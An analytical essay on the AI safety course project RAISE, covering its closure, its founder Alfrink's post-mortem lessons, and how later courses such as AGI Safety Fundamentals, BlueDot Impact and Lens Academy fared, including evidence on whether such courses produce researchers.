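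When Alfrink asked what version of RAISE would be worth funding, he got a tentative offer of a personal grant, on the condition that he use it to take a step back and figure out what AI safety needed. He declined for "career-strategic reasons", which he did not explain. These may have related to his plan to spend the next 5 to 10 years building up capital and preparing for another venture.

The offer supports Habryka's version of what he had recommended, since it would have funded one person to think, without a team or anyone to advise. It also suggests that the misunderstanding may have come from the phrase "what AI safety needs". Habryka was talking about what has to happen for AI to be safe, while RAISE's plan addressed what the field was short of, such as training and coordination.

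The insider who told Alfrink that the field needed quality more than quantity thought RAISE's aim would not help, so better lessons could not have met this objection. They could have satisfied the fund's manager, who liked the aim but was disappointed by the product.

The insider's argument is strongest if poor research harms people other than the person doing it. Experienced researchers may have to read and correct it, and newcomers may learn from it or have trouble finding the good work. An additional mediocre researcher could then leave the field slightly worse off. But this doesn't show that the field benefits from being hard to enter. When people have to find and understand scattered papers alone, the ones who get through are partly those with the most free time. A course could bring in able people who would otherwise give up. Alfrink gave no examples of the low-quality research, so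 it is hard to tell how serious the problem was.

Alfrink gave the lack of runway, his reduced belief in RAISE's importance and tiredness as his reasons for quitting, but did not rank them. In a December 2021 comment on *EA is vetting-constrained*, he gave most weight to the backer who had talked with him every month, and wrote that he did not know how much longer he would have continued without that person.

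Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because RAISE was already short of it on 3 June, when it was planning a year of work and looking for recruits. It still hoped for funding because it believed a grantmaker wanted what it was proposing, and one section of the plan was headed "Funding might not be a problem". Habryka's comment on the plan ended that belief, and RAISE stopped operating the same month. *RAISE post-mortem* doesn't mention the consulting plan, but the July announcement and the timing both suggest that criticism of the plan finally ended the project.

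On 4 September 2019, before Alfrink had published his own account, Chris Leong claimed in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE* that the trial had ended the project. None of the people who answered Leong addressed the claim. RAISE's June plan contradicts it. In that plan, the team reported the disappointing trial but still announced another year of work, and it attributed its loss of interest in the course to "other developments". The trial may still have mattered indirectly, since a clearly positive result would have given RAISE something to show funders.

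### What was left

The July post contained the mathematics curriculum in nearly plain text, so that people could find it without using the course software. The lessons on inverse reinforcement learning and on Christiano's proposal stayed online. In November, Alfrink invited anyone to reuse the material or continue producing it.

The first person to comment on the curriculum asked why people thought AI safety required so much mathematics. The commenter compared the problem to taming sheep, where someone could discover selective breeding without knowing any genetics, and worried that useful people would see the list and conclude that they had nothing to contribute. Another reader replied that breeders and evolution do get results this way, but with no guarantee that the results are free of hidden flaws, and that researchers need mathematics to prove that an AI design is safe. The first commenter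 conceded that mathematics might be necessary to check an insight, even if not to have one. A third reader thought it was enough to reason well in at least one area of mathematics.

Alfrink planned to turn RAISE's Facebook group into a place to discuss how people enter AI safety in general, and asked for moderators. Robert Miles continued making videos with his own grant from the fund. Alfrink had started working as a software developer at a Dutch governmental bank two weeks before he published his review. He said he had enjoyed being a founder and was open to offers from people looking for a co-founder. A commenter warned him that it can be hard to stay motivated through 5 to 10 years of preparation. By the end of 2021, he had applied for funding for another project.

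## The lessons Alfrink drew and what later courses show about them

Alfrink ended *RAISE post-mortem* with six lessons for his former self and warned that they might not suit other people. The lessons on volunteers, capital and funding come fairly directly from what went wrong at RAISE. Those on insiders and motives rely more on interpretation, and the last, on careers, is a guess that he wanted someone to check against data.

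### Volunteers, capital and funding

Alfrink advised against relying on volunteers, but said this depended on the task and on people's incentives. RAISE's volunteers wrote lessons, work that required regular attendance over months and probably did little for their careers. Unpaid work can go better when people get more out of it. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, wrote in a comment on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that the fellowship's mentors are volunteers. They choose the people they work with and presumably get help with research they already wanted to do.

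The second lesson was to start with capital, by which Alfrink meant a network, knowledge of the field, experience of running things, some savings and proof of ability. He had started with almost none of these and called the project "downright quixotic". This prompted a reader to ask why the project had seemed a good idea.

Expertise would clearly have addressed only one of the three reasons he gave, his naivety about the work. He also wrote that the prediction of an early singularity had made him feel compelled to act, and a well-connected founder who believed it would have felt the same urgency. The third reason was the project's gradual growth, and money and contacts might even have made it easier to expand too far. The lesson is still sensible but partly circular, since people usually build a network and a track record by running something.

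Alfrink also thought founders should know in advance how they would get funding. He thought a project that is always scrambling for money has not solved its funding problem, even if it never goes broke, and that there should be long periods when nobody has to think about money. RAISE is good evidence that scrambling for money harms a project. It's less clear what better plan a student with no connections to funders could have made in 2017.

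RAISE planned to build a good course and let its quality attract funders. The closure of AI Safety Support suggests that this can fail even when people like the result. AI Safety Support was a small organisation that coached newcomers, published a newsletter and handled money for other projects. When it announced an indefinite pause, users and colleagues thanked it warmly. It had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. Money was only part of the reason, because the person running it was also burnt out and did not want new offers.

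The delay did more damage than a missing grant, because it led an individual donor who could have paid for a year to hold back. The donor assumed that the fund's managers had concerns and enough money. In fact the fund was short of money, and would already have rejected an application below its usual standard. Alfrink described a similar case in 2019, in which three funders deferred to a fourth that kept postponing its decision. A funding plan therefore has to cover a late answer as well as a refusal. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, and EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team, which may shorten such waits.

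### Insiders, motives and the best years of a career

Alfrink's fourth lesson was to consult insiders, even though they would feel like an out-group and he would find them hard to respect. A fairly successful researcher had told him that an hour spent influencing someone's next 100 hours is probably worthwhile if it turns up a consideration that doubles their impact.

This can be true even if most conversations produce nothing. Suppose a conversation has a 5% chance of doubling the value of the newcomer's 100 hours. The expected gain is 5 hours of the newcomer's work, or 4 after subtracting the hour the newcomer spends talking. The conversation is worthwhile if the researcher's hour is worth less than four of the newcomer's, but a leading researcher's hour may be worth more.

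Researchers readily gave RAISE helpful advice when it asked which topics to cover, but it asked much later what version of the project would be worth funding. Asking earlier might not have helped, because one of the insiders Alfrink talked to was Richard Ngo, who went on to design a much more successful course. Ngo later wrote that he was confused about why he had not thought of the course's main shortcut when they discussed RAISE.

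The fifth lesson was that Alfrink had been meeting a need to be personally relevant as well as trying to do good. He thought this was normal, but that he could have met the need with far fewer resources by organising meetups. This self-criticism is plausible, but nobody else can check it, and he admitted in the comments that he was not very good at knowing his true motivations. He also didn't identify a decision that the motive had made worse. The need to be relevant could explain why RAISE kept expanding, but so could a sincere belief that the field urgently needed people.

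Finally, Alfrink guessed that a person's most impactful years have 100 times the impact of their median year. He expected his own to come no earlier than his 40s, so he thought he might do better to spend his 20s finding ways to multiply his later impact. He changed "average" to "median" after a reader pointed out that the original claim was impossible.

Suppose two equally good years account for all the impact of a 50-year career. Each of those years has half the total impact, while the average year has a fiftieth, so each good year has 25 times the average impact. If a single year had all the impact, it would have only 50 times the average. In general, the best of n years cannot have more than n times the average impact, provided no year does harm.

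The ratio to the median has no such limit, because a few very good years don't raise the median. If 48 years have an impact of 1 and two have an impact of 100, the best years are 100 times the median but only about 20 times the average. Another reader noted that the ratio to the median could easily be infinite, since many people may have no positive impact in more than half of their working years.

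The correction makes the claim possible but not likely, and Alfrink called the 100 a figure of speech. Even if a career's impact is concentrated in its best years, his plan works only if those years come late and result from years of preparation. The plan could fail because, as one reader warned, motivation is hard to maintain for 5 to 10 years. It could also fail if a singularity arrived before his best years, and the prediction that had hurried him into starting RAISE put one in the early 2030s.

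### Why the Cambridge course did better

In November 2021 Alfrink added a note to the top of his post-mortem, saying that AGI Safety Fundamentals, a Cambridge-run course on the safety of artificial general intelligence, looked likely to succeed where RAISE had not. He was surprised to conclude that the main reason was the organisers' use of existing readings instead of writing their own, rather than more money, more time or more senior people. He thought this made the course "orders of magnitude easier" to produce and let them concentrate on delivery. He was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of it.

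*AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) describes a course with eight weeks of material, with one to two hours of core reading in a typical week, followed by several weeks for a project. The organisers put participants into groups of four to six with similar knowledge of machine learning and safety. Each group met online for an hour and a half a week with a facilitator to discuss the readings and exercises. The first half of the curriculum covered the reasons for worrying about AGI, and the second half covered proposed solutions. The most recent round at the time had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

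The course was also much shallower than RAISE's, which is part of the reason it took less effort. RAISE devoted eight lessons to inverse reinforcement learning, which was one of four techniques covered in a single week of the later course. MIRI's approach, the reason for RAISE's 20 levels of mathematics, shared a week with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

Later history gives Alfrink's explanation considerable support. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that two people spent two weeks assessing applications and one person spent three months on logistics. That is about four person-months, not counting facilitators or curriculum design, for a course that made 342 offers. RAISE's volunteers had needed roughly three months to make a prototype lesson.

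A course built on existing readings was also easier to correct. A former participant pointed out that the second week's required readings now assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and substituted a different reading. To make a similar change, RAISE would have had to revise a script and perhaps film it again.

But RAISE had already reused material. Its mathematics track assigned textbook chapters, and its second track in 2019 adapted Christiano's articles. So the use of existing readings can't fully explain the difference between RAISE and later courses.

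RAISE also had less teaching material to choose from. The published outline of the Cambridge course lists 23 dated core readings for its seven main weeks. Ten date from 2020 or 2021, after RAISE had closed, and only seven from before 2019. This doesn't prove that RAISE had nothing suitable, since course designers often prefer recent work and several organisations already had public reading guides in 2017. RAISE could probably have run reading groups in 2018, but with a worse reading list.

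Choosing the list took expertise too. Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind and was working at OpenAI by the time of Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He wrote at least two of the core readings himself, including the introduction to machine learning. When Alfrink posted his note under Ngo's announcement, Ngo replied that he had used existing material partly because he had no time to write much and partly because other EA university programmes already did so. He thought it was more important to start with a specific group of people who have a problem and make the simplest thing that solves it. He had asked himself what would have helped his past self most. In 2019, he said, he was still working out what he thought about AI safety, so he was not thinking about teaching it.

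This fits Habryka's complaint that RAISE was teaching a subject it did not yet understand. A team in that position may find it as hard to pick the right readings as to write them. Original material can also work when experts make it. *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (Vika and Shah, 2025) announced such a course, made by Google DeepMind's alignment researchers.

The course began with a few reading groups in Cambridge, so money seems to have mattered more for its growth than for its start. Even so, Alfrink probably gave money too little weight. In December 2021 the organisers announced that they would pay each facilitator $1,000 for eight weeks at two to three hours a week, or about $42 to $63 an hour. The 2022 course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. RAISE had asked for $30,000 to cover a year. Even with pay, BlueDot struggled to find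 enough facilitators in 2022 and later hired people to facilitate half-time or full-time, which gives some further support to Alfrink's lesson about volunteers.

Live discussion is probably the best rival explanation. Clifford, a former participant, started an EA Forum thread to collect reflections on the course. One person valued being accountable for the readings and being able to misuse terminology, or say things that made no sense, and get corrected. RAISE, by contrast, delivered its lessons through software. One of the Cambridge organisers recalled that about three-quarters of participants attended all eight discussions, compared with completion rates of around 20% for large open online courses. The attendance figure is from memory and the organisers selected their participants, so the gap overstates the effect of the groups.

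Existing readings explain well how a small team could offer a whole course quickly. The groups probably explain more of why people kept going.

### BlueDot Impact and Lens Academy

The organisers founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to run courses full time, and *Announcing BlueDot Impact* mentioned work with teaching experts to make the discussions more engaging. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By late 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its courses, which now also cover AI governance and biosecurity, and it had 20 staff and had raised $71 million. But when its *Startup studio* page appeared in 2025, BlueDot Impact was training thousands of people a year with a team of five, hardly more than RAISE had in Blackpool.

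Large grants came after the course had shown it could attract students. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5 million over two years in *BlueDot Impact general support 2024* (2024), and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a later grant of $25.6 million over three years. RAISE had hoped for the same order of events, but the Cambridge organisers had something to show funders much sooner.

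BlueDot then took up part of RAISE's original plan. In *Case for support 2024-2026*, it confirmed that it had grown by using existing resources, but complained that academia gives people little incentive to explain concepts well and that many arguments had not been presented accessibly. Alfrink had started RAISE for much the same reason. BlueDot had begun writing its own material and was considering videos. Alfrink's lesson from 2021 may therefore be mainly about order: teach with existing material first, find out where students get stuck, and then write only what is missing. According to *Course portfolio vision*, BlueDot also interviewed more than 50 experts before redesigning its courses in 2025. RAISE had thought it lacked the resources for that kind of preparation.

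BlueDot estimated in 2024 that about 100 student groups ran versions of its courses. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still has weekly facilitated sections for eight weeks but assigns no work between meetings.

Lens Academy has taken the reuse of existing texts further. Its six-week introductory course uses a single main book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's review, explains that students first write down what they remember of a chapter, then record their doubts, and then answer questions about it. An AI tutor comments on their answers and explains difficult passages, so it can supply some of the explanations that RAISE's volunteers spent months writing. Students also discuss the book in weekly groups and check each other's progress in pairs. The review is very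 favourable, but it is one account by someone who already believed AI safety was important. The participant also thought the course did not try to produce researchers in six weeks, and shouldn't.

### Whether courses produce researchers

A course can attract and please thousands of people without producing researchers. Even completion is hard to interpret. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 67% of BlueDot's participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, so if nearly all completed projects were submitted, about 28% of participants produced a good one. A good project is better evidence of research ability than attendance, but BlueDot's projects are much shorter than the work of a research career.

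BlueDot's most detailed career figures come from its 2022 course. BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. By early 2024 the number was 123, or 36%, based on a survey and searches of their online profiles. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said before the course that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not shown any intention to, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

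Twenty people is about 6% of those offered places, and at £440 a student the course would have cost about £7,500 for each of them. That would be cheap if the estimate is right, and the estimate leaves out anyone among the 85 who got a job sooner or did it better because of the course. But interest in AI grew enormously between 2022 and 2024, and some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. BlueDot did not compare its students' careers with those of the 108 applicants, out of 450, whom it had turned down. It also counted everybody working on AI safety, so the figures do not show how many became researchers.

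BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, a claim that is harder to assess. If that held for all 10,000 people it has trained, about 2,500 would have found such roles. But its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in October 2026 that only about two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well, and many of them never took a BlueDot course. The 25% could still be true if it covers only recent graduates, or includes biosecurity and other jobs, but BlueDot gives no definition.

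Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, made the same criticism after checking 17 training programmes, including BlueDot. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their results. At MATS, 30% of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argued that such motivated people were the most likely to get into research on their own.

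Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. If scores near the cut-off are mostly noise, the two groups should be alike except that one took the course, so a later difference in careers would be good evidence of the course's effect. Most programmes are too small to do this alone and would have to combine their data.

Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that a cohort's three best participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that this comparison would miss them. The objection applies Alfrink's power law to people instead of years. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants may also be the ones who need the programme least. They may also be hard to identify. In one set of 60 junior researchers that Thomas-Walters cited, a senior researcher had initially rated the two who later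 did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Kidd answered that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster, and cited a survey in which 78% of those who answered thought that, if they had not joined MATS, they would "possibly" or "probably" never have produced their publication. The survey result is more relevant to research than job counts, but it still relies on participants' guesses. ML4Good responded to the audit with its own impact assessment, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

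Even a good comparison of applicants would not show whether the field gained anybody. If a graduate gets a job that an equally good person would otherwise have taken, the course has not increased how much work gets done. Thomas-Walters cited an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, nearly as many as Erwan thought were working in the whole field. The same review did find shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists an article on the hiring needs of more than ten AI safety organisations. According to its title, they most need people who can "hit the ground running". BlueDot's courses last 25 to 40 hours, which is enough to introduce someone to the field but not to give them that kind of experience.
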